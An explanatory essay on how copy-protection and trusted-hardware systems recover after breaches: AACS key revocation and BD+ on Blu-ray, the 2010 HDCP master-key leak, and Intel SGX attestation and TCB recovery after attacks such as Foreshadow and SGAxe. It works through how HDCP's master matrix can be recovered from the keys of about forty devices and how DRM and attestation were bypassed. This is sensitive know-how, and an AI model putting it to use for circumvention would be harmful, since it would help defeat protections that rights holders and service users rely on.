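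By February 2007 Felten and Halderman had not seen any discs that used sequence keys, and they could not explain why. Their readers suggested two plausible reasons. One was that everyone already knew which two programs the hackers were using, so there was nothing to trace. The other was that the studios may have been struggling to produce discs in the new formats and had left the more complicated features for later.

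### BD+, or new code on every disc

New keys alone don't stop attackers from using the same method again. BD+, a second layer of protection on some Blu-ray discs, let studios change the security code as well as the keys. Kocher's firm developed BD+ with Fox, Sony and Panasonic, based on the 2003 proposal that each film should come with its own security program.

A player that supports BD+ contains a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs a program stored on the disc. The program checks the player's certificate, looks for tampering, and can patch an insecure player. Before pressing the disc, the studio overwrites parts of the film with random data and hides the original data inside the program. The player receives the original data only if it passes the checks, so someone who decrypts the disc without running the program gets a damaged film. Several studios gave BD+ as their reason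 for choosing Blu-ray over HD DVD.

SlySoft announced a partial success against BD+ in November 2007 and removed the protection completely in March 2008, although one analyst had predicted that it would take ten years to break. The studios then issued new code, as Kocher and colleagues had recommended. SlySoft's AnyDVD software could not copy the Blu-ray of *Jumper*, released in May 2008, and SlySoft needed several months to catch up. More new versions followed in November, and SlySoft could copy all current discs again by 29 December. Another version appeared with *Australia* in February 2009. SlySoft could copy that film after 34 days, but *Slumdog Millionaire* and a few others took longer.

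These delays were valuable because they covered much of the period when a new film earns the most. They were also an improvement on the first AACS revocation, which SlySoft defeated before the discs were officially on sale. BD+ had the practical advantage that its new code came with the film, so a studio didn't have to wait for customers to update their players.

Independent Security Evaluators had called this kind of protection "time-limited" in 2005, and BD+'s advantage lasted about two years. Its programs changed, but they all had to run on the virtual machine already built into players, and by November 2008 Doom9 members had written open-source software that could play the early BD+ discs. In October 2009 a second copying program, MakeMKV, could handle every BD+ disc released by then. Four more companies were selling similar products in 2010, and in 2013 the developers of the free VLC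 player published a library that let other programs do the same.

### The record since 2007

AACS LA kept issuing new Media Key Blocks. A later post on Freedom to Tinker described a "treadmill" in which the industry changed its keys every ninety days and attackers promptly extracted the new ones. By then, four generations of discs had been released, and the popular copying tools could decrypt them all. *A Spotter's Guide to AACS Keys* (Eckersley, 2007), a talk accompanying slides from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also reported that SlySoft was breaking Media Key Blocks faster than AACS LA could update them.

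Forum posts give dates for some of these rounds:

| Media Key Block version | First discs on sale | Copying first reported | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 5 days before release |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | none |
| 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | about 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | about 6 months |

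The half-year gaps probably overstate the recovery. The first three rows record when AnyDVD could copy the discs, while the last two record when hobbyists on Doom9 reported success, and SlySoft may well have succeeded earlier. The gaps do suggest that people who relied on free, public keys were now waiting months, compared with a day in 2007.

The version number reached 78 in August 2022 and has since risen to at least 82, although AACS LA skipped some numbers. Researchers have also extracted keys for AACS 2, the version used on 4K discs, from PowerDVD.

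For people who copy discs, revocation has become an occasional nuisance. In *AACS Key Revocation*, a discussion on MakeMKV's forum from around the time of versions 65 and 66, a user reports that after they inserted a recent disc, their drive stopped working with MakeMKV, even for older films. The drive's revocation list was working as intended, more than a decade after the first leaks. The user fixed the problem by installing the current version of MakeMKV, which had a new key. Another member added that owners of certain drives with modified firmware would hardly be affected, although a change to the encryption might still require an update.

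Legal and diplomatic pressure may have hurt SlySoft more than revocation did. The company closed in February 2016, citing "recent regulatory requirements". At about the same time, AACS LA asked the American government to put Antigua on a watch list of countries that fail to protect intellectual property. A successor in Belize, RedFox, took over AnyDVD and lasted until June 2024.

### Cost and delay

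It would be unfair to judge AACS only by whether people could copy films. Schneier's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) noted that both disc formats were designed to restore security for future films after such breaks, though he wanted to see how well this would work. The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007) said the WinDVD update was meant to make hackers "start from scratch". By that standard, a new block is useful if it makes copying slower or more expensive, even if somebody eventually breaks it.

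Felten's model may also undervalue weak protection. One reader pointed out that attackers could already decrypt any DVD, so C was zero for CSS and, by the formula, the studios kept nothing. Yet the studios went on using CSS, which the reader explained by saying that awkward tools and legal risk still put people off copying. Another reader, Ray Cromwell, predicted that AACS would survive because the studios had already paid for it and most people would not bother to search for a download of 15 to 50 gigabytes. AACS did survive, though downloads of that size have since become much less of an obstacle.

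There is some evidence that revocation raised the cost of attacks. In early 2007 the most effective attackers were hobbyists who gave their results away. Within about a year the lead had passed to SlySoft, which sold its software, AnyDVD, and had to keep updating it. But SlySoft could spread that cost over all its customers, and AACS's restrictions gave people a reason to become customers. Felten's laboratory, for example, owned an HD DVD drive and discs but, as far as he knew, no monitor compatible with AACS. AnyDVD solved that problem for people who had paid for their films and only wanted to watch them.

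Corel's update in April 2007 did not affect hardware players, and nobody had reported a problem with them at that point. In *AACS LA talks about cracked keys*, a spokesman for the AACS side stressed that the original attack was on certain software players and was not a widespread break. That is a reasonable defence of the system, but the first revocation therefore gave little evidence about the feature that distinguished AACS from CSS, a tree that allowed the licensing body to exclude one living-room player among millions. The licensing body had used it to exclude two computer programs whose users could download a replacement.

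## Secrets that cannot be replaced: HDCP and its master key

AACS protects a film until the player decrypts it. The player then sends the picture along a cable to the screen, and a pirate who could record it there would not need to break the disc's encryption. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the picture on that cable. Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000) set out the first version, and an Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP), licenses HDCP to companies that make players, set-top boxes, computers and televisions.

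Before a player sends its highest-quality video, it checks that the screen is licensed and agrees on an encryption key with it. Felten explained this exchange in *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006). It has to work between any licensed player and screen, even if rival companies made them ten years apart and neither has ever been online. DCP can't give every possible pair its own key, so it gives each device a set of numbers that the device can use to work out a shared key with any other.

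### How two devices agree on a key

DCP's master secret is a 40-by-40 matrix of 56-bit numbers, about 11 kilobytes in total. DCP uses it to compute the keys for every device.

Each device has a public identity called a selection vector, a string of forty bits of which exactly twenty are ones. The device also has forty private numbers, which DCP computes by adding the twenty rows of the matrix that correspond to the ones in the vector.

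When someone connects a player to a screen, the two devices exchange selection vectors. Each device uses the other's vector to choose twenty of its own private numbers and adds them up. Both get the same total, which they use to encrypt the picture.

A matrix with three rows shows why the totals match. The arithmetic here is modulo 16, which means subtracting 16 whenever a total reaches 16 or more. (HDCP does the same with 2⁵⁶.)

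```
       1  2  3
M  =   2  5  4
       3  4  6
```

Device A has the vector (1,1,0), so DCP adds the first two rows and gives A the sum, (3,7,7), as its private numbers. Device B has the vector (0,1,1), so it gets the sum of the last two rows, (5,9,10). B's vector has ones in the second and third places, so A adds its second and third numbers and gets 7 + 7 = 14. A's vector has ones in the first and second places, so B adds its first and second numbers and gets 5 + 9 = 14.

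If the two vectors are u and v, the devices' private numbers are Mu and Mv, and the devices compute v·Mu and u·Mv. Both totals are the sum of the entries where the rows chosen by one vector cross the columns chosen by the other. In the example those entries are 2, 3, 5 and 4. The totals match because M is symmetric, meaning the entry in row 1, column 2 equals the entry in row 2, column 1, and so on. The real matrix doesn't have to be symmetric, because players get their numbers from its rows and screens get theirs from its columns.

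HDCP also has a revocation list. If someone extracts a screen's private numbers and builds a recorder that poses as that screen, DCP can add the screen's vector to the list. New discs carry the list to players, which then refuse to send films to any device with that vector. The licence also allowed DCP to list a device at the request of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service.

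### Forty devices are enough

This scheme is weak because DCP computes every key by addition, which subtraction can undo. Suppose a third device, C, has the vector (1,1,1) and the private numbers (6,11,13), and someone has extracted the private numbers from all three devices. C's numbers minus A's are (3,4,6), the third row of M. C's numbers minus B's are (1,2,3), the first row. A's numbers minus the first row are (2,5,4), the second row.

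That person now has the whole master secret and can create devices that DCP never licensed. Forged device D, with the vector (1,0,1), gets the sum of the first and third rows, (4,6,9). If D connects to B, D computes 6 + 9 = 15 and B computes 5 + 10 = 15, so B can't distinguish D from a licensed device.

With forty rows, an attacker needs the private numbers of about forty devices. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues published this attack in November 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, and found that a desktop computer could do the calculation in a few seconds. Forty devices chosen at random would be enough only about 30 per cent of the time, because some vectors add no new information. The chance rises to 94 per cent with 44 devices and 99.9 per cent with 50.

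An attacker could get the numbers by taking devices apart or analysing player software. They could also buy them from DCP, which charged manufacturers $16,000 for 10,000 sets of keys, or $1.60 a set. As Crosby and colleagues put it, DCP "sells a large portion of its master secret" to each customer. Any manufacturer with a full batch could compute the matrix without opening a device.

AACS avoids this weakness with its one-way functions, but HDCP's designers gave up that protection to save money. They told Crosby's group that they wanted the whole system to use fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic units of a chip, which ruled out standard public-key cryptography. The cryptographer Rolf Blom had described a very similar scheme in the early 1980s. He saw that users might pool their keys to break it, and he tried to maximize the number of users this would take for a given amount of storage.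 HDCP stores forty numbers in each device, so it can withstand at most 39 leaks, which is very few for a consumer product.

Crosby had listed the possible remedies in a note in May 2001. DCP could limit itself to 39 different vectors, but huge numbers of devices would then share each one, and revoking it would cut them all off, as with CSS. DCP could also revoke every vector that an attacker could construct from the leaked ones. That would work for the first few leaks, but after forty suitable ones it would exclude every device in the world. The third option was to replace the addition with something harder to undo, which meant a new protocol, and the last was to give up.

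In the November paper, Crosby and colleagues recommended standard cryptography, which they thought would fit into 30,000 gates. The change would have been far cheaper then than later, because television manufacturers had not yet adopted HDCP. But by 2006, Felten wrote in *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, the paper had apparently had no effect on Hollywood's plans.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law against circumventing copy protection, discouraged further warnings. It led another cryptographer, Niels Ferguson, to withhold his findings about HDCP. In a statement accompanying Crosby and colleagues' 2001 paper, Crosby wrote that he did not expect to analyse any more such schemes while the DMCA remained unchanged.

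### The leak of September 2010

On 13 September 2010, someone posted a 40-by-40 matrix of numbers on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, with instructions for making keys from it. Intel confirmed three days later that the matrix was genuine. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said that Intel could use it to generate valid device keys but did not know who had posted it or how they had got it.

In December 2024, the hackers segher and Wanda explained how the secret had got out in *The master key*, a talk at the CCC's annual congress. They said that they had derived the matrix from public sources and "a bunch of cheapish hardware", and had made money in the process. The secret had therefore come from the products, not from a leak inside Intel or DCP, much as Crosby and colleagues had predicted nine years before the matrix was published.

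By January 2011 researchers at Stony Brook University in New York had extracted the private numbers from 41 monitors and computed the matrix from them. They used ordinary hardware and did not visibly damage the monitors.

### Why the revocation list stopped working

Felten explained the consequences in *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a post on Freedom to Tinker. Anyone with the matrix can compute the private numbers for any vector. An eavesdropper on the cable sees both vectors, so they can work out the key and decrypt the picture. A company without a licence can make devices that licensed products accept, so HDCP no longer controls who receives the picture.

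DCP could still add an unlicensed recorder's vector to the revocation list, but the recorder's maker could then compute new numbers for another vector almost instantly. Each vector has forty bits, of which twenty are ones, so there are about 138 billion possible vectors. Listing them all at five bytes each would take about 690 gigabytes, far more than a Blu-ray disc can hold, and would also exclude every licensed device.

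A list of approved devices would not have solved the problem either. Vectors are public, so the maker of a recorder could copy the vector of a real television and compute the matching private numbers. DCP could not then block the recorder without also blocking the television.

DCP could not simply change the matrix, because devices with numbers from the new matrix can't agree on a key with devices that have numbers from the old one. Suppose the 5 in the middle of the small matrix becomes a 6. A new device with B's vector would get the numbers (5,10,10). When it connects to device A, which has the old numbers, A computes 14 and the new device computes 15. Changing the matrix would therefore have required customers to replace their players and screens at the same time.

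Revocation works only if nobody but the authority can admit new devices to the system. If an outsider can also admit them, revocation can't fix the problem. The authority needs a new root of trust, and every device has to enrol again. The same would be true if someone stole the AACS licensing body's records, or the key a manufacturer uses to sign certificates for its AI chips. HDCP was unusual because an attacker could recover the authority's secret by compromising enough ordinary devices.

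### Custom hardware and the DMCA

Intel gave two reasons why HDCP would remain effective. Its spokesman Tom Waldrop told Dark Reading that Intel did not believe anyone could exploit the matrix with software alone. If someone built an unlicensed device instead, Intel could sue under the DMCA.

This leak differed from the one that defeated CSS because exploiting it required hardware, while DeCSS was a program that anyone could download. A news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) concluded that the threat came from "shady hardware makers" who might sell illegal circuit boards. The blog's readers were not convinced. One thought that a $300 to $500 general-purpose board would be enough if it had an FPGA, a chip that its owner can reconfigure with a downloaded design.

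Fourteen months after the leak, a group in Germany bypassed HDCP for less money. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011), Tim Güneysu and Benno Lomb, a final-year student, placed an FPGA board between a Blu-ray player and a television. The board decrypted the film and sent it to an unprotected screen. The parts cost about 200 euros, and the work was a degree thesis.

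Even so, the Bochum researchers thought pirates would have little interest in the method, because easier ones existed. A player decompresses a film before sending it to the screen, and a two-hour high-definition film at 24 frames a second then comes to about a terabyte. A pirate would have to record this at 150 megabytes a second and then compress it again. The same film takes up less than 50 gigabytes on a Blu-ray disc, and programs such as AnyDVD could already copy the disc. The leak therefore did little harm to the studios, but this was mainly because AACS was easier to break, so it is not evidence that HDCP still worked.

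Some people wanted to use the matrix for things other than copying. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang built a device that could place text or pictures over a protected video. *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* explains that the device replaces some of the encrypted pixels with its own and never decrypts the original video. On this argument, it does not circumvent copy protection in the legal sense.

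Other uses do require decryption. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from the DMCA, and Huang (2017), represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked for one that would cover HDCP. The petition listed uses such as remixing video, recording it to watch later, and comparing several streams on one screen. A coalition of rightsholders, the Joint Creators, replied that Huang really wanted to distribute an illegal device called the NeTVCR. In October 2018, eight years after the matrix became public, the government refused the exemption, citing a lack of legal and factual support, as infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office* (2018) reported. Decrypting an HDCP signal without permission could therefore still break American law. DCP's lawyers announced the victory in Thompson Coburn's *DCP wins important copyright case* (2018).

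Licensing also survived, as Felten had predicted. He expected mainstream manufacturers to keep buying licences because HDCP was "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". In 2010 Intel said there were several hundred licensees, and by the end of 2015 DCP had more than 550. A large manufacturer that sells televisions in American shops could lose a great deal in a lawsuit. The law gave the studios much less protection against people who build recorders at home or sell them from abroad.

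### HDCP 2 and the screens already sold

DCP published the first specification for a replacement, HDCP 2, in October 2008, before the leak. The cryptographer Matthew Green described a later draft in *Reposted* (2012), on the blog Cryptography Engineering.

HDCP 2 uses standard public-key cryptography. Each screen has its own private key and a certificate signed by DCP. The player checks the certificate, chooses a random secret and encrypts it so that only that screen can read it. Someone who extracted the private keys from a million screens would learn nothing about the key DCP uses to sign certificates, and DCP could revoke each extracted key.

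HDCP 2 had to replace the key exchange as well as add certificates. Crosby and colleagues had considered adding certificates to the original scheme and concluded that this would achieve "very little". Certificates would have stopped attackers from inventing identities, but attackers with the matrix could still have eavesdropped on any connection or cloned any existing device.

The new protocol also had flaws. Green found that an attacker could recover the secret from an earlier connection, which might let them decrypt a recording of that connection. An attacker could also defeat a test meant to ensure that the screen is close to the player. Another researcher, Martin Kaiser, confirmed the more serious flaw on a Samsung television and a Samsung phone. Green took the analysis offline for about three weeks so that companies could respond, and DCP published version 2.2 with changes that appeared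 to fix both problems. But Green noted that the changes helped "at least in new devices", and publishing a new specification does not update televisions people already own.

The older screens also kept HDCP 1 in use. A player with HDCP 2 can send a picture to an HDCP 1 television only if it supports the old version too, and a player that didn't would have been useless to most customers. Companies also couldn't easily recall what they had sold. A reader of Felten's post, writing as HDMI Developer, pointed out that cable and satellite companies had committed to set-top boxes for ten years or more. The Bochum researchers expected the weakness to persist for years because of compatibility with old devices.

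DCP compromised by letting studios mark individual films so that players send them only to devices with HDCP 2.2, not to older screens. This suited ultra-high-definition (4K) films, because most people needed a new television to watch them anyway. Players could still send ordinary high-definition films under HDCP 1, which anyone with the published matrix could decrypt. Like a new Media Key Block in AACS, HDCP 2.2 protected new products but left old ones exposed.

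### Converters between the versions

Some early 4K screens did not support HDCP 2.2, which created a market for converters. In November 2015 the Chinese company LegendSky released the HDFury Integral, a small box that let these screens show 4K films. Pirated 4K videos from Netflix and Amazon appeared the same month. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection “Stripper”* reported that it was still unclear how the pirates had copied them. The cable was a more attractive target than it had been for Blu-ray, because streamed videos had no disc to copy.

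Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky on 31 December. Their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) called HDCP 2.2 the only widely adopted protection for 4K video on its way to a screen, and warned that studios might make fewer 4K films if HDCP 2.2 failed. LegendSky answered that its device converted the protection to an older version rather than removing it, and said the DMCA allowed this. It also brought counterclaims for defamation and monopolisation, according to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims*.

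LegendSky's distinction mattered legally but made little technical difference, because once a converter has changed a 4K film from HDCP 2.2 to HDCP 1, the published matrix is enough to decrypt it. The complaint also quoted advertising suggesting that the Integral could leave the film unencrypted.

No court decided whether LegendSky was right. The two sides settled in the spring of 2016 and dropped all their claims, TechRaptor reported, but they did not publish the terms. Ace Deal, a smaller seller in California, admitted that it had violated the DMCA by selling 2,078 devices that removed HDCP, according to TorrentFreak's *4K Content Protection Stripper Must Pay 5 Million in Damages* (2016). It agreed to pay $5.2 million, or about $2,500 for each device. Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016) described the payment as potentially crippling.

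The lawsuits did not remove converters from the market. Readers of OSNews' *Analyzing the Monoprice Blackbird HDCP 2.2 to 1.4 Down Converter* discussed one that contained a licensed HDCP 2 chip and that an American retailer sold under its own brand. One reader concluded that people could now record any 4K film, even if they could not decrypt the original source. That is probably right for anyone willing to buy both a converter and a device that uses the matrix, and the converters undid much of what HDCP 2.2 had gained.

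HDfury's *From the most persecuted to the first ever fully compliant device* helps explain how this happens. HDCP's rules require a box between a player and a screen to identify itself as a "repeater", which has to pass a long series of tests. The company says that other manufacturers' boxes all identify themselves as "receivers", as a television would. The player then receives a valid certificate and cannot detect that an older screen is connected behind the box. About two years after the lawsuit, HDfury announced that the Integral had passed the tests at a DCP-authorised centre, and thanked DCP for its help.

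If a converter that breaks the rules contains a licensed HDCP 2 chip, DCP can revoke the chip's certificate, which DCP itself signed, without affecting anyone's television. Revocation would not stop a recorder that used the matrix from 2010, because the recorder could switch to another identity.

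## Patching and proving the patch: how Intel SGX was meant to recover

Unlike HDCP devices, Intel's processors can get new keys after sale. Intel built this ability into Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the TEE it introduced in its processors in 2015. When someone finds a flaw in SGX, Intel can issue a patch. A patched processor can then compute new keys and use them to prove to a stranger that it has the patch. Anati (2016), an Intel engineer, described this process in the workshop talk *TEE* and argued that a TEE is more robust if its maker can update more of it.

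### What attestation tells a remote party

SGX runs sensitive programs in protected areas called enclaves. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the computer's memory chips, and stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading it. The user must still trust the processor, a few enclaves that Intel supplies, and the processor's microcode, the low-level Intel code that controls how the processor carries out instructions.

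Signal, a messaging service, planned to use an enclave to protect its users' address books. A phone would send its owner's contacts to an enclave on Signal's server, and the enclave would reply with the ones who use Signal. The company would never see the list. Before sending anything, the phone asks for attestation, which takes three steps in SGX:

1. The processor produces a report that contains a hash of the enclave's program and a hash of its developer's public key.
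2. The quoting enclave, a program that Intel wrote and signed, checks that the report came from the same processor, then signs it with the processor's attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
3. The phone, or a service it relies on, checks the signature and the program's hash.

The quote also shows whether the enclave is in a debugging mode that lets outsiders inspect it, and how up to date the processor's security patches are. It can carry data for setting up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. It doesn't show that the enclave's program is free of bugs. Swami (2017) warned in *SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient* that developers also have to analyse how their enclaves interact, because attestation is only a precondition for security.

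Each processor leaves the factory with two root secrets, the root provisioning key and the root seal key. Intel keeps a copy of only the provisioning key. When an enclave needs to store data on disk, the processor uses the root seal key to compute a sealing key, and the enclave encrypts the data with that. SGX stores the attestation key in the same way, so the computer's owner has an encrypted copy of it. Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues pointed out in *SGAxe* that this is dangerous, because anyone who obtains the sealing key can decrypt the attestation key.

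### TCB recovery step by step

The trusted computing base of SGX includes the processor's circuits, its microcode, other firmware and Intel's own enclaves. According to Intel's *Platform TCB*, most of this can change after sale, except for the circuits and the keys built into them. Even a flaw in the circuits may be repairable, because new microcode can often work around it. Intel calls the whole process TCB recovery:

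1. Intel writes and signs corrected code, usually microcode.
2. It gives the corrected code a higher security version number.
3. The owner installs the code, often as part of an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. The processor then computes new provisioning and sealing keys from its root secrets and the new version number.
4. The processor uses its new provisioning key to prove to Intel that it has the correction, and registers a new attestation key.
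5. Intel publishes the new version as the current standard. Checks on quotes from unpatched processors now return "out of date", and remote parties can refuse to deal with those machines.

An owner can't fake the repair, because old code can't compute the new keys. As a simple example, suppose a processor allows for ten versions of its microcode. Its circuits compute the key for version 10 from a root secret, apply a one-way function to get the key for version 9, apply it again for version 8, and so on. If the owner loads version 3, the circuits release only the version 3 key. The microcode can compute the keys for versions 2 and 1 from it, but can't reverse the function to get the key for version 4.

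Once the owner installs version 4, the new code receives the fourth key and can compute the third key from it, so enclaves can still read files they stored before the update. An attacker who extracted the third key can also read old copies of those files, much as a revoked Blu-ray player can still decrypt old discs. But the attacker can't read anything that enclaves seal with the fourth key.

This design also deals with rollback. A processor doesn't store microcode updates permanently, so it has to load them each time the computer starts, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues. An owner can therefore go back to an older version. SGX doesn't need to prevent this, because the processor will then compute only the old keys and its quotes will be out of date.

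Originally the processor computed these keys so early that an operating system could not raise the version number by loading new microcode later, so the update had to come through the BIOS. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes a newer method for some flaws, in which the operating system loads the microcode, shuts down every enclave, raises the version number and restarts the enclaves. Other flaws still require a new BIOS and a reboot. Intel began its 21st numbered recovery in February 2026. It covered only TDX, a newer Intel technology that protects entire virtual machines but still relies on an SGX quoting enclave for attestation.

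Remote parties set their own rules for machines that are out of date. They can refuse them immediately, allow them a grace period, or refuse only those with a particular flaw. An example policy from Intel accepts a version for seven months. Some flaws also require changes to the enclave's program. Intel's service then warns that the program may need hardening, but it can't check whether the developer has done this. Signal's software treated this warning as a pass.

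Recovery also depends on Intel continuing to support the processor. After a certain date, Intel stops providing security updates to the general market, though it may sell extended support. Once the next recovery after that date begins, attestation results for the processor include a notice from Intel that standard support has ended.

### Letting repaired machines back in

AACS could exclude a standalone player but could not readmit it. WinDVD users could download new keys, but only ordinary software protected those keys. SGX's trusted computing base (TCB) recovery readmits any processor that installs the patch, which is meant to remove the flaw that exposed the old keys. The new keys come from a secret inside the hardware.

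Recovery also makes stolen attestation keys obsolete without anyone having to find them, because every processor has to get a new key and all the old ones go out of date together. AACS LA had to identify which player had leaked before revoking it, whereas Intel only has to understand the flaw. But this works only if remote parties reject the old keys. A service that still accepts out-of-date machines, perhaps because many of its customers haven't updated, will also accept the stolen keys.

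TCB recovery can't replace the root secrets. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that Intel keeps each processor's root provisioning key to support attestation. Someone who stole these root keys could probably compute the provisioning keys for every processor and every future version, so raising the version number would achieve nothing. But an attacker can't reconstruct the root keys from a few dozen products, as happened with HDCP, because the factory generates each processor's key at random.

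### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen secret

An attacker who reads the memory of Signal's enclave on one server gets the contacts that phones have sent to that server. This is a serious breach, but it affects only one service and one machine.

An attacker with the attestation key can sign a quote for any program. They can write an imitation of Signal's enclave that runs as ordinary software, put the real program's hash in its quote, and wait for phones to send it their contacts. They can also use the key to impersonate an enclave that holds people's cryptocurrency, even on a computer without SGX. This works even if the real enclave has no flaws and isn't running. In *SGAxe*, van Schaik and colleagues observed that only the attestation key distinguishes a secure enclave from a malicious simulator.

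Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) argued in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* that SGX is brittle because Intel implemented attestation partly in software. Intel did so because some of the attestation rules were too complex to build into circuits. The quoting enclave therefore relies on the same protection as every other enclave, and a flaw that lets an attacker read enclaves can also expose the key that signs their attestations.

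### EPID and DCAP: privacy against precise revocation

Intel's first attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), put processors into groups. Each processor had its own private key, but a single public key could check signatures from the whole group, so a remote party learned that a genuine Intel processor had signed a quote without learning which one. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) explains that this was meant to protect users' privacy. If a home computer always signed with an identifiable key, a bank and a film service could compare records and discover they shared a customer.

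A group could contain millions of processors, so an attacker with one stolen key could pass as any of them. *SGAxe* discusses what this would mean for Town Crier, a service that supplies data from websites to automated contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. To guard against one compromised machine, a contract might ask eleven machines for the same data and accept the majority's answer. An attacker would have to compromise six machines if each had an identifiable key, but if signatures are anonymous, one stolen key is enough to pose as six machines and decide the result. Anonymity therefore brings c, the cost of each additional machine in the formula F + cN, close to zero.

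EPID also had a less private mode, in which a service could link two quotes to the same machine without learning which machine it was. In that mode, the contract could detect that its six machines were really one. Van Schaik and colleagues noted that Intel did not recommend the fully anonymous mode by default.

Intel could still revoke an EPID key. If a stolen key became public, Intel could list it, and anyone checking a quote could reject signatures made with it. If Intel had only a forged quote, it could list that quote's signature. Every processor in the group would then have to prove in each new quote that it had not made the listed signature, which the thief could not do with the stolen key. But each listed signature added another proof to every quote, and someone first had to recognise a forged quote, even though its signature looked like any other. As a last resort, Intel could revoke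 the entire group, including millions of processors whose keys were still secret.

In 2018 Intel introduced an alternative for servers called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which uses ordinary certificates. Each processor derives a certification key from its root provisioning key, and Intel issues a certificate for that certification key. The processor uses the certification key to sign its attestation key, and anyone can check the signatures back to Intel's root certificate. A forged quote therefore identifies the machine whose key the attacker stole, and Intel can revoke that machine's certificate without affecting any others.

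DCAP gives up anonymity in return. Each machine has a permanent identifier, although the owner can control which enclaves can access it. Losing anonymity matters less in a data centre, where customers usually know who runs the machines, than on a home computer.

Intel seems to have made the change mainly for large companies that wanted to run their own attestation services, rather than for revocation. Its orientation guide to DCAP mentions networks with no internet access, customers who did not want to outsource decisions about trust, and customers whose requirements conflicted with EPID's privacy features. DCAP lets customers check quotes using local copies of Intel's certificates and revocation lists. As with Blu-ray, this delays the effect of revocation, because a revoked certificate keeps working at a data centre until the operator downloads a newer list.

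Intel closed the EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025. Intel said that many of the processors using it were too old to receive updates and that newer ones supported only DCAP.

### The attacks that forced recoveries

Before 2018, attacks on SGX relied on mistakes in particular enclaves, according to defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023). An enclave's developer could fix those mistakes. The attacks in this table exploited the processor itself, so Intel had to provide the fix.

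| Attack | What it exposed | Attestation keys taken | Repair | Microcode issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | All of an enclave's memory | Yes | Clear the cache on leaving an enclave; turn off hyper-threading | Second quarter of 2018 |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Encryption keys, and control over some calculations | No | Disable software control of the voltage | Fourth quarter of 2019 |
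| SGAxe (2020) | All of an enclave's memory | Yes | New microcode to stop the leak | Second quarter of 2020 |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Part of an enclave's memory, and its registers | Yes | New microcode; turn off hyper-threading | Fourth quarter of 2022 |

Foreshadow exploited the way processors save time by starting work on instructions before checking whether the program is allowed to run them. If it isn't, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. Two teams independently found that they could use these traces to read an enclave's secrets, even if its code had no flaws and wasn't running, and reported this to Intel in January 2018. They also extracted attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave, and Intel's server accepted the quotes they forged.

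The new microcode removed the data from the cache, but a second program could still read it while the enclave was running if hyper-threading let the two share a processor core. Attestation results now include a warning to remote parties if hyper-threading is switched on. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) wrote on their website, *Foreshadow*, that victims would probably find no trace of the attack in their logs. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that nobody used the attack.

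Plundervolt abused a control that lets software change the processor's voltage. Too low a voltage causes arithmetic mistakes, which researchers used to recover encryption keys from enclaves and to create memory errors in bug-free programs. They did not break attestation, but according to defuse.ca, a well-engineered version of the attack plausibly could have, since attestation relies on similar cryptography. After Intel's repair, attestation showed whether the voltage control was locked.

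In 2021 another attack, VoltPillager, produced similar errors by controlling the voltage from outside the processor. The survey by van Schaik and colleagues lists no microcode update for this attack, because SGX was never meant to withstand it.

SGAxe is the most troubling of the four for TCB recovery because it worked on a fully updated machine that Intel's server had just confirmed as trustworthy. The researchers ran the quoting enclave five times, reconstructed its sealing key in seconds on an ordinary laptop, and used it to decrypt the attestation key. They then forged a quote with the words "This enclave should not be trusted" in the field for the program's hash, and Intel's server approved it. They also used the stolen key on a second computer, which had been failing attestation because of a flaw in its graphics unit, and the server accepted that computer as the first one.

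Intel had tried to fix the underlying leak in November 2019, but the patch was incomplete. The researchers had told Intel about the remaining problem in October, and they published their first results on 27 January 2020. Intel scheduled the new microcode for 9 June, 134 days later. Until then, remote parties could not protect themselves from this attack by insisting on up-to-date machines, because attestation could prove that a machine had the patch but not that the patch worked.

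ÆPIC Leak was a simpler flaw in which reading certain unused addresses returned data left over inside the processor. Researchers used it to extract attestation keys from the quoting enclave. It affected only Ice Lake and Rocket Lake, the two newest of the eight processor families in the survey, so an owner who had bought a new processor to escape the earlier flaws could have acquired this one.

Defuse.ca advised developers to assume that SGX would soon be vulnerable again to a publicly known flaw, perhaps for six to twelve months while Intel prepared a fix. It suggested not placing much trust in any trusted execution environment until researchers were finding attestation-breaking flaws only about once every three years. They had found three such flaws in SGX between 2018 and 2022.

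## Late and unused repairs: what happened on deployed machines

Intel can repair many flaws in SGX by releasing new microcode, but the repair only takes effect once the computer's owner installs it. An attacker who owns a machine can choose not to install it, so a remote party has to refuse any machine that lacks the patch.

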